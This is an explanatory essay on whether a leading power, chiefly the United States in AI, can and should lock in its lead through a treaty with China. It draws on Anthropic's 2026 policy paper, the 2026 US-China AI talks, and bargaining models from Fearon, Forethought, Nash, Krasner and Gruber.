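# Locking In a Leading Power's Terms by Treaty, and Whether It Is Good for the World

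## What it means to lock in a lead by treaty

A state that is well ahead of its rivals in an important technology can use its lead to negotiate terms that keep it ahead. If those terms are written into a treaty, they still bind after the lead has shrunk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial example. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The main case today is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China is the nearest rival. In any such negotiation, the *leader* is the party with more of the relevant capability at the time, and the *weaker side* is the party with less.

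### The proposal in its current form

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, is a prominent recent statement of the idea, though it does not go as far as proposing a treaty. It describes two possible states of the world in 2028, by which time Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, expects AI to be transforming economies and societies. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China cannot match what US laboratories can do in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

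Anthropic thinks policy decides between the two. It says that if the United States and its allies act soon, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It recommends tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against unauthorized distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and support for American AI exports. None of these measures requires an agreement with China. The company uses "lock in" to mean securing an advantage for some years through the leader's own efforts.

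The paper gives several reasons for wanting the lead. Powerful AI could let an authoritarian government carry out surveillance and repression without the many human enforcers it now depends on. It could also shift the military balance, most immediately in cyber operations. And a close race could push companies to release models before testing them properly and discourage governments from regulating for fear of falling behind. To support its concern about Chinese safety practice, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly harmful requests. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went along with 94% of them, while American reference models did so for 8%. These figures are evidence of a difference in safeguards, but they don't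 show that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead, which the argument about racing requires.

Anthropic discusses diplomacy only briefly in the paper, but it calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite to ensuring that democratic states can achieve favorable terms" with authoritarian ones. It says talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, and it expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It offers no historical cases for this, and it does not specify what the favourable terms would contain or how long they would run. It asks for a "near-term" lead and supports dialogue with Chinese experts on safety, but it does not propose a treaty. Still, a government that accepted this reasoning and thought its lead might not last would want to get good terms in writing while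 the lead was near its height. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that its recommendations would constrain.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related point on the day the paper appeared, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting in Beijing and their delegations were discussing AI "guardrails". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China had the lead. Bessent also said that the United States would build its own best practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world".

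Chinese state media gave the opposite explanation for the diplomacy. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had asked for the September summit on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side gave an account favorable to itself, and the existence of talks fits both. Bessent's remark is therefore better read as a statement of the American theory than as evidence for it.

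### Leads, treaties and lock-in

A *lead* is the margin by which the leader's capability exceeds that of its nearest rival. The size of the American lead depends heavily on what is measured. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead in models at "at least several months", but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. The gap in chips is far wider. An analysis that Anthropic cites projected that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study put the American advantage in available computing power at roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls.

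Bessent has been less exact. In May he described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", though he said their industry was very advanced, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). By 20 November he was speaking specifically about chips, and said China was "probably many years behind" in trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

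A country can be years ahead in chips but only months ahead in models, because chips are just one way to obtain a good model. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models to talented Chinese researchers, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and distillation. Inspectors may be able to count chips, but a treaty limit on chips would not by itself keep the gap in models at any particular size.

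Measuring a lead in months hides a further difficulty. Let C(t) be the capability of the leader's best model at time t, and suppose that the rival reaches each level L months later. The gap in capability at time t is then

G(t) = C(t) − C(t − L).

If capability grows at a steady rate of r points per month, a lead of L months is a capability gap of r × L points. At one point a month, a 12-month lead is a gap of 12 points. If progress speeds up to three points a month, the gap from the same 12-month lead grows to 36 points. Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, partly because AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. This is one reason it considers a lead of one or two years by 2028 so valuable.

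*Peak lead* is the moment when the leader's margin over its nearest rival is largest. It may be identifiable only afterwards. Anthropic thinks it very likely that 2026 will look in retrospect like the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. Yet in its favourable scenario the gap is still widening in 2028, so the peak would come after that, and in its unfavourable scenario the largest margin may already be in the past. A negotiator in 2026 cannot reliably tell which scenario the world is in.

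A *decisive strategic advantage* is a much more demanding condition, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals if it chose to. None of the estimates above shows a lead that large, and Anthropic does not forecast one. The company is wary of the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects the contest to continue. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate the terms of a treaty, but a state that is merely ahead needs the other side's consent, and the other side can refuse, delay or demand concessions in return.

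A *treaty* is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments also make arrangements that are not legally binding, such as joint statements, regular dialogues and informal understandings between leaders. A government can usually drop these with few legal consequences.

*Lock-in* means that a treaty's terms would be very hard to change even if the parties' power or views changed. *Entrenchment* means using a treaty's terms to preserve or enlarge the advantage that produced them. Suppose state A has ten times as many advanced chips as state B. If both promise, permanently and with no right of withdrawal, never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, that is lock-in without entrenchment, because the promise is very hard to undo but does not protect A's advantage in chips. If B instead agrees to buy no advanced chips for two years, after which the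 agreement lapses, that is entrenchment without lock-in. A permanent ban on B's purchases would be both.

A treaty can entrench a lead even if its terms are the same for both sides. If A and B both freeze their stocks of chips at present levels, the ratio stays at ten to one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After the Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. The first concrete results came with Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported, based on a White House fact sheet, that the two countries would regularly exchange views on risks and benefits and would set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The fact sheet does not define "incident".

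The two governments used different words for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts, and the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The texts agree on the substance, namely the dialogue and the channel.

The second result came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military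 understanding. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now it is best to treat the agreement as a shared position that one government has announced.

The channel concerns warnings, and the Shenzhen understanding concerns how both militaries use AI. Neither fixes the two countries' relative capability, because neither limits how many chips a country may own or how capable its models may become. By the definitions above, the two arrangements involve no entrenchment and very little lock-in. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said, as AsiaOne reported, that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

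The United States continues to compete with China by limiting its access to advanced chips. Washington imposes these limits on its own authority and can tighten or relax them without asking Beijing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which is in the company's second tier, and Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it.

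So far the leader has also been the more reluctant party. At the September summit Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he hesitated to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They differed in much the same way in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

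This is hard to reconcile with using a lead to obtain good terms. A government that sees most rules as a threat to its lead is unlikely to propose any, however strong its position. But public statements don't always show what a government would accept in private, and Bessent has been more open. Before Shenzhen, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

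Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, judges in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present. He recommends that each country improve the safety of its own systems and tell the other something about how it does so. He also opposes using the dialogue to bargain, for instance by trading Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, arguing that a country will not do difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession. If he is right, the kind of leverage Anthropic describes would be of limited use for safety, since it could get a country to sign an agreement without getting it to make the sustained effort that safety requires. Leverage might still work for terms that an outsider can check, such as a cap on chips.

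Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main unfinished business.

### Three separate questions

The case for going further and negotiating a treaty when the leading power's lead is near its peak depends on three questions. Answering one does not settle the others.

*Does a larger lead get better terms?* Anthropic and Bessent both assume that a lead helps, but Bessent was explaining why talks take place at all, and a rival may agree to talk and still concede nothing. A larger lead also changes what the leader wants, because a state that expects to do well without an agreement has less reason to make concessions to get one. The record of 2026 does little to answer the question. The United States was ahead all year and obtained no limit on Chinese capability, but there is no public sign that it asked for one in these talks.

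The terms may not last, because the weaker side may sign while it is behind and then catch up. It would then have both a motive to reopen the agreement and the power to do so. A treaty might run for decades, much longer than a lead of 12 to 24 months, so something other than the lead would have to keep the terms in place.

Treaty terms can favour the leader and last a long time, yet still be bad for most of the people who live under them, including people in countries that had no part in the negotiation. Anthropic gives reasons for preferring that democracies be ahead of the Chinese Communist Party around 2028, but those reasons concern two particular political systems over a few years. They carry much less weight for a treaty still in force in 2080, when the countries involved may have very different governments and most of the people bound by the terms will have had no say in them.

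## How a lead turns into treaty terms

A lead affects treaty terms by changing what each side expects to get if the talks fail. This is the side's *no-deal outcome*, and it has no reason to accept a treaty that gives it less. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a simple example. Two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side (an expected $50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70.

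The *surplus* is what is left to divide after each side gets the equivalent of its no-deal outcome. In this example, it is $40. If the two states split it equally, each ends up with $50 in total.

Now suppose that one state pulls ahead and would win a war with probability 0.7. Its no-deal outcome rises to $50 and its rival's falls to $10. The surplus is still $40, and splitting it equally gives the leader $70 and the rival $30. The leader gets $20 more than before without bargaining any harder, because each side first gets the value of its no-deal outcome and they split only what is left.

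Let p be the leader's chance of winning a conflict, and let c₁ and c₂ be what the conflict would cost the leader and the weaker side, as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both will accept a deal that gives the leader a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Avoiding the conflict saves them c₁ + c₂ in total, and if they split this surplus equally, the leader gets p + (c₂ − c₁)/2. A state gets more if it is more likely to win, or if a conflict would hurt it less than it would hurt its rival.

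This assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. If each state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each values war at $60, so together they demand $120 out of $100. Fearon points out that they can't both be right, and that rational states should know some acceptable deal exists. They may still fail to find it, because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it. If Washington and Beijing each believe their own side's account of why the 2026 talks took place, at least one will overestimate what it can demand.

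### A race with one winner

The appendix to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to such systems, considers two great powers, which it calls the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. With a deal, they can divide the 10,000 units as they like. Both sides know p, the leader's chance of winning the race.

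Forethought measures how much each side values its resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. A state with these preferences is strongly averse to risk, since losing nearly everything hurts it far more than doubling its holdings would help.

The least that each side will accept follows in three steps. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the race gives the leader an expected utility of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p. A guaranteed amount x is exactly as good as the race when log₁₀ x = 4p. The leader will therefore accept any amount above 10^(4p). The weaker side wins with probability 1 − p, and the same steps give it a minimum of 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is

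S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds each side would settle for as little as 100 units, 1% of the prize, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

Forethought leaves the division of the surplus to the negotiators, so predicting it requires a theory of how they bargain. The most widely used is *Nash bargaining*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over their no-deal outcomes. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off, two sides in identical positions gain equally, the outcome doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's utility, and removing an option they would not have chosen doesn't change it.

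In Forethought's model, the rule gives the leader the amount x that maximises

[log₁₀ x − 4p] × [log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p)].

When p is 0.9, for example, the product is 0.33 for an even split and reaches its maximum of 0.92 when the leader receives about 8,850 units. The table gives the results for four values of p. For comparison, the last column shows the results of a cruder rule that gives each side its minimum plus half the surplus in units.

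| Leader's chance of winning (p) | Least the leader accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Surplus | Leader's share, Nash bargaining | Leader's share, surplus halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 88.5% | 69.9% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 93.8% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 98.5% | 95.6% |

Under Nash bargaining, the treaty gives the leader a share close to its chance of winning the race. A leader with a 90% chance of getting everything, for example, trades that chance for a guaranteed 88.5%. This is about 150 units less than the leader would get on average by racing, but the leader no longer runs a 10% risk of ruin.

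The same lead can still produce different terms, however. When p is 0.9, both sides prefer a deal to the race if the leader's share of the resources is anywhere from 40% to 99.9%. The leader will accept an even split until p reaches about 0.925. At p = 0.9, the two bargaining rules in the table differ by almost 19 percentage points, even with the same odds and preferences. Nash bargaining favours the leader because the weaker side has much more to lose if the talks collapse, so it will give up most of the surplus to prevent that. Other considerations, such as simplicity, could favour an even split. Oran Young, who studied how states negotiate international institutions, argued that agreement is more likely when a simple and familiar solution is available.

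The range narrows as the lead grows. When p is 0.99, the leader will not accept less than 91%, while the weaker side would accept about 0.01%. As its lead grows, the leader gets a larger share but has less reason to sign. Under Nash bargaining, it ends up about 4,900 units above its minimum at p = 0.9 but only about 730 above it at p = 0.99.

### What the result depends on

The surplus in this model comes entirely from risk aversion. If utility is linear, so that each extra unit is worth the same as the last, the race is worth 10,000p + (1 − p) units to the leader and 10,000(1 − p) + p to the weaker side. These add up to 10,001, one more than a deal can divide, because the loser of the race keeps a unit that Forethought does not count in the deal. With no surplus to share, the two sides have no reason to sign.

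The surplus would return if conflict destroyed resources. Fearon observes that either the costs of fighting or a dislike of risk is enough on its own to create a range of acceptable deals. The next table shows the surplus recalculated under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Surplus at p = 0.9 | Surplus at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's model | 6,016 | 879 |
| Milder risk aversion (square root of resources instead of logarithm) | 1,763 | 193 |
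| Winner gets 9,000 and loser keeps 1,000 | 1,530 | 173 |
| No risk aversion | −1 | −1 |
| No risk aversion, but the race destroys a fifth of the winner's prize | 1,999 | 1,999 |

Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption, since it means that a government with a 90% chance of dominating the world would settle for 40% of the resources. Fearon needs only the much weaker condition that leaders prefer half of what is at stake to an even chance of all or nothing. He thinks that most do, since they normally want to keep their territory and power. With the milder preferences in the second row, the leading government would demand at least 81% when p is 0.9, and the surplus to divide would be less than a third as large as with logarithmic utility.

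The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything matters about as much. If the loser kept a tenth of the resources instead of a ten-thousandth, losing would be much less damaging, and both sides would have less reason to insure against it. Two governments that expect no decisive winner therefore have less to gain from such a deal than Forethought's figures imply.

In the last row, unlike in the others, the surplus does not shrink as the lead grows. A leader that is nearly sure of winning has almost nothing to insure against, so it gains little from a treaty that only reduces risk. But it still gains from a treaty that prevents damage it would suffer whether it won or lost. This matters for the theory that a commanding lead is the best time to negotiate, because a leader far ahead has a substantial reason to sign only if the race itself is harmful to it, for example because it could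 lead to war or because companies rush to release unsafe systems.

A further assumption is that each side cares only about its own holdings. *Realists*, who treat power as the main factor in international relations, expect states to care about their rivals' gains too. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of theories of international cooperation, describes a distinction between goods like butter, which a state values for their own sake, and goods like guns, whose value depends on how many the other side has. It reports that Manfred Efinger and Michael Zürn tested the distinction on a set of East-West conflicts and found support for the hypothesis that agreements are hardest to reach over values and over goods like guns.

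Suppose, in Forethought's model, that each side cares only about the ratio of its resources to its rival's, measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Winning the race is then worth +4 and losing it −4, so if the leader wins with probability p, its expected utility is 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4. The weaker side's expected utility is the negative of this, so only one split leaves both sides as well off as the race would. At even odds that split is 50:50, and when p is 0.9 it is about 1,585 to 1 in the leader's favour. Real governments presumably care about both their own holdings and the ratio. The more they regard AI as a weapon rather than a source of wealth, the less room there is for a treaty that divides it.

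Forethought's arithmetic also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. But a deal is possible even if both are fairly confident of winning, because an even split is worth more than the race to any side that puts its own chances below about 92%. If each puts its own chances at 95%, their minimum demands add up to more than 12,600 units and no deal is possible. Young thought that uncertainty could even help, by leading negotiators who do not know the limits of an acceptable deal to spend less effort on dividing fixed gains and more on finding new ones. He and Gail Osherenko directed a study of six attempts to negotiate environmental and resource agreements in the Arctic, and the results mostly supported his hypotheses about what makes such bargaining succeed. The stakes there were far lower than in a contest for dominance, so the cases are weak evidence that two great powers would react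 to uncertainty in the same way.

The arithmetic also leaves out two things that could happen after the treaty is signed. First, it treats the agreed shares as guaranteed, but Forethought warns that a party confident of taking most of the resources by breaking the deal would have a strong motive to do so. Second, it assumes that the shares don't affect the odds, but an AI treaty might well cover chips, and a state that gives up chips becomes weaker in the next negotiation. In a separate paper on bargaining over assets that affect bargaining power, such as territory, Fearon found that one state's holdings can shrink through a series of small concessions without any war. His result requires that a small transfer never causes a sudden jump in the chance of victory. That may not hold for AI if, say, a certain amount of computing power lets a country automate its own AI research.

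### Power as a choice among good deals

In the models so far, any treaty the two sides sign leaves both better off than having no treaty. Power affects only how they divide the gains. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this pattern in international arrangements for radio, satellites and telephones. Many scholars at the time explained international institutions as solutions to a shared problem, such as a lack of information or trust. Krasner replied that such a problem usually has many solutions. They lie along the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals in which neither side can gain without the other losing. States want to reach the frontier but disagree about which point on it to choose.

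One of Krasner's examples is the allocation of radio frequencies. Every country loses if transmitters interfere with one another, so every country wants some allocation. Allocation caused little conflict before the 1970s. Later, new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and states began to fight over who would get which frequencies. Krasner argued that the outcome depended mainly on the states' relative bargaining power, and that the rules changed as power did. He still saw value in the institutions, since all parties would have been worse off without them.

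He also describes two fields in which power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. These were radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). The states formed no common arrangement, and the stronger ones did as they pleased. These cases count against the view that the largest possible lead produces the best treaty, because the stronger states had large leads and no treaty resulted. But the states also disagreed about principles, so it is unclear from these cases whether inequality alone would have prevented an agreement. American chip controls look similar, since the United States can impose them without China's agreement.

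### When the old situation is no longer available

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that some states join institutions voluntarily even though they lose heavily compared with the situation before the institution existed. Gruber attributes this to *go-it-alone power*, the ability of a few important states to profitably set up an arrangement by themselves. Once they do, an outsider can join or stay out, but it can't return to a world without the arrangement.

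Suppose a country's position is worth 40 to it. Its main trading partners then form a bloc, which reduces the value of its position outside the bloc to 20, and the bloc offers it membership on terms worth 30. The country joins without being threatened, because 30 is better than 20, but it is still 10 worse off than before the bloc existed.

Gruber's main cases are the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and European monetary integration. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" NAFTA but joined, without being bullied, because they feared being left behind. *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), by the political scientist Terry Moe, summarises Gruber's argument about Europe. In that account, Germany and France created the European Monetary System, and Italy and Britain joined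 although they would have preferred no such system.

The logic is sound, but it is harder to show that particular cases fit it. Showing that Mexico lost from NAFTA requires knowing what its government expected from joining, what it expected from staying out, and what it would have had if the United States had never acted. Moe accepts the argument but notes that these expected benefits are difficult to calculate. Accounts also differ on which states led. Moe describes Canada as one of the leaders, while Gruber, in his 1999 paper, counts it among the reluctant. Richard Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised its insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with its explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

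A state's continued membership in an institution is also weak evidence that it gains from belonging. Some scholars argue that states would leave if they did not gain over the long run. Gruber answers that leaving would not restore the old situation, because the states that benefit would carry on without the one that left.

Go-it-alone power works only if the leader does well even when others refuse. A bloc that shares advanced chips and models among its members could meet this condition, because the members would benefit whether or not China took part. A treaty that limits AI capabilities probably would not, because a leader that observed the limit alone would give up part of its lead and get nothing in return. To secure such a treaty, the leader has to offer the weaker side something better than it would get from racing, as in Fearon's and Forethought's models.

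### When "both sides agreed" means that both gained

Moe compares Gruber's argument to a robbery. A mugger demands your money or your life, and you hand over the money. The exchange is voluntary in a narrow sense, since you would rather lose your wallet than your life. But the mugger has removed the option you would have chosen, which was to keep both. Moe concludes that the victim is better off than if he had refused, but worse off than before the mugger appeared.

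A signature is therefore good evidence that the government expected to do better under the treaty than by refusing at that moment. Whether it did better depends on how well it judged its prospects and understood the terms. A government that overestimates its rival's lead may sign away more than it needs to.

Whether both sides also gained compared with the time before the leader used its power depends on the terms. In Forethought's example, each power holds 10 units today. When p is 0.9, the race is worth only 2.5 units to the weaker side, so it would accept 3, losing 70% of what it has now. It would also sign for the roughly 1,150 units that Nash bargaining gives it, so its signature alone doesn't show whether it is better off than today. If the terms leave a state above its earlier position, it has gained compared with both that position and having no deal. Otherwise, much depends on whether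 the leader worsened the state's no-deal outcome or whether that would have happened anyway.

American chip controls illustrate the difficulty. Suppose China accepted limits on its AI systems and Washington relaxed the controls in exchange. China would probably be better off than under the full controls, but it might be worse off than before Washington imposed them. Some would call that coercion. Others would reply that a mugger has no right to the wallet, but a country has no duty to sell its best chips to a rival, so withholding them takes nothing from China that it was entitled to. Bargaining theory cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what each country is owed.

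A leader can also obtain a signature by refusing to discuss terms the other side would like better. Moe treats this as a second way of controlling the agenda. If Washington would discuss only a permanent limit on Chinese chips, Beijing might sign it, even though both governments would also have preferred a ten-year limit to no agreement. Both would be better off than with no deal, but Beijing would be worse off than under the ten-year limit, which it never had the chance to accept.

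Agreement between the signatories also doesn't show that a treaty benefits anyone else. Moe makes this point about theories of how democracies begin, in which two groups strong enough to threaten each other agree on rules and impose them on the whole population. The rules benefit the two groups but may not benefit the rest. Forethought's two powers are in much the same position, because they divide 10,000 units that stand for all future resources, and no other country takes part in the bargain.

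## When the leader and the weaker side want to sign

The bargaining models treat the leader's chance of winning the race, p, as fixed. In practice, p changes as companies release new AI models and build new chip factories, so each side can sign now or wait to see which way the odds move.

### Why both sides might sign early

Forethought argues that, under certain assumptions, two powers that share beliefs about the odds should sign as soon as they can, even if one is already well ahead. The argument starts from how rational forecasts behave. If both governments expected p to rise from 0.8 to 0.85 by next year, they would already put it at 0.85. Today's p is therefore their best forecast of tomorrow's, a property that mathematicians call being a *martingale*:

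E[p(t + 1) | p(t)] = p(t).

The surplus is *concave* in p, meaning its graph is shaped like an arch. When p is 0.8, the surplus is 8,409 of the 10,000 units at stake. A rise in p to 0.9 would reduce it by 2,392 units, but a fall to 0.7 would add only 944. If the two changes are equally likely, the expected surplus tomorrow is 7,685, which is 724 less than today. Waiting shrinks the expected surplus whatever the starting odds, because the average of a concave function over uncertain outcomes is always below its value at the average outcome.

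Even so, one side may gain by waiting. Suppose each side always gets its no-deal minimum plus half the surplus. The leader would receive 5,789 units today. If it waits, it will receive either 6,989 or 5,308, and with logarithmic utility that gamble is as good as a guaranteed 6,091, so it prefers to wait. The weaker side would receive 4,211 today, but waiting is only as good for it as a guaranteed 3,759, so it wants to sign at once.

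Forethought proposes that the weaker side give the leader extra units in return for signing. In this example, the leader needs at least 301 extra units, and the weaker side would give up as many as 452 to avoid the wait. Both prefer signing today to waiting if the leader's share is between 6,091 and 6,241.

The two sides together gain about 151 units by signing early, much less than the 724-unit fall in the expected surplus. If they sign tomorrow instead, they will still divide the full 10,000, so they lose only certainty about the terms by waiting. They stand to lose far more if one side might win the race before they sign, because a win would leave nothing to negotiate.

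Whether the leader holds out depends on how the two sides divide the surplus. Under Nash bargaining, the leader's share closely tracks its chance of winning, so waiting would barely improve the terms it can expect, and its dislike of risk leads it to sign now. The table compares the two rules when p is 0.8 today and equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7 tomorrow. The figures for waiting are the guaranteed amounts that each side would consider as good as waiting.

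| Rule for dividing the surplus | Leader: sign now | Leader: wait | Weaker side: sign now | Weaker side: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus halved | 5,789 | 6,091 | 4,211 | 3,759 |
| Nash bargaining | 7,848 | 7,805 | 2,152 | 1,895 |

Under these assumptions, nobody can plan to sign when the leader's chances are at their peak. If both governments knew that p was at its highest, they would expect it to fall, so their estimate today would already be lower. The leader might see in 2030 that its chances were best in 2026, but it could not have known this at the time. Both governments might, however, correctly predict that a 12-month lead will shrink to six. They would already have included that in their estimate of who will eventually win, so the prediction gives neither of them a reason to change its plans.

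### A leader that expects to decline

In Fearon's model of preventive war, p is the leader's chance of winning a war fought today. That chance can fall predictably, for example when everyone can see a rival building weapons factories.

The two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Let d be the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now, and let c be the leader's cost of war. If the leader's chance of winning is p₁ now and will fall to p₂ next period and stay there, it prefers to fight immediately when

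p₁ − d × p₂ > (1 − d) + c(1 − d)².

With d = 0.9 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the leader's odds will fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.35 and the leader fights. If they will fall only to 0.78, the left-hand side is 0.098 and the leader does not fight. Starting from 0.8, the leader fights if its odds will fall below about 0.77.

With d = 0.9, the prize is worth 10 over all periods, so fighting now is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the leader. If the leader waits, the most the weaker side can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that the odds are even, so the weaker side only has to give the leader what it could get by fighting then, which is 5 − 1 = 4, or 3.6 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6 to the leader, compared with 7 for fighting now.

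Both states would be better off with a treaty that gave the leader 75% of the prize in every period, worth 7.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the weaker side. But once the odds were even, the weaker side could cut the leader's share to 40%, and the leader would accept this rather than fight. The leader foresees this, so it does not believe the weaker side's promise to keep the treaty. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon stresses that the leader attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

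A leader that foresees its own decline therefore has an unusually strong reason to want binding terms while it is ahead, but that decline will also give the weaker side the power to break them. Fearon gives the example of Russia before the First World War, whose leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would not attack first. He thinks such a deal would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

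Fearon also notes that the weaker side may avoid attack by limiting the sources of its growing strength. In the example, the leader would have no reason to fight if such limits kept its odds at 0.77 or higher. A weaker side could therefore have its own reason to accept entrenchment. A limit on how many chips it owns would also be more believable than a promise to behave well once it is strong, if the leader could check the limit and the weaker side could not quickly reverse it.

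Powell (2006) generalises the result in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showing that bargaining fails when one side's power grows within a single period by more than the surplus. Powell measures power by what a state could secure by force, and assumes that the growing state promises its rival as much as it credibly can, which is everything except what it could later secure by force. Fearon instead assumes that the growing state takes the whole surplus once it is strong. The table applies both assumptions to the example, with war costing each side 1.

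| Leader's odds after the fall from 0.8 | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the weaker side later takes the whole surplus | Value of waiting if the leader later takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.50 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

A leader that expects to fall to even odds fights in both cases. If it expects to fall to 0.7, its choice depends on how well it expects to bargain after its decline.

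Speed matters more than the total size of the fall. In another version of Powell's model, war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake. If that fraction is a fifth and both sides are patient, peace breaks down when the odds of winning move by more than 25 percentage points in one period. A slow decline of the same total size would leave room for a deal at every step. Fast AI progress could therefore make agreement harder even if it did not change who ended up ahead.

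*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race to build AI far more capable than people. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war. However, a war between nuclear powers could do each more harm than the whole prize is worth, and a declining leader would then accept even a steep loss of power rather than fight. It could still use milder forms of pressure, such as sabotage or tighter export controls.

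### Terms that affect the next negotiation

A treaty on AI might change how strong each side is when they next negotiate. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) shows that a state can lose territory in small steps without a war. The final outcome depends on how much extra territory improves a state's odds of winning a war. If the effect is small, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division. If the effect is large and the states start out unequal enough, the smaller one loses all or nearly all of its territory, conceding at each step because fighting would be no better.

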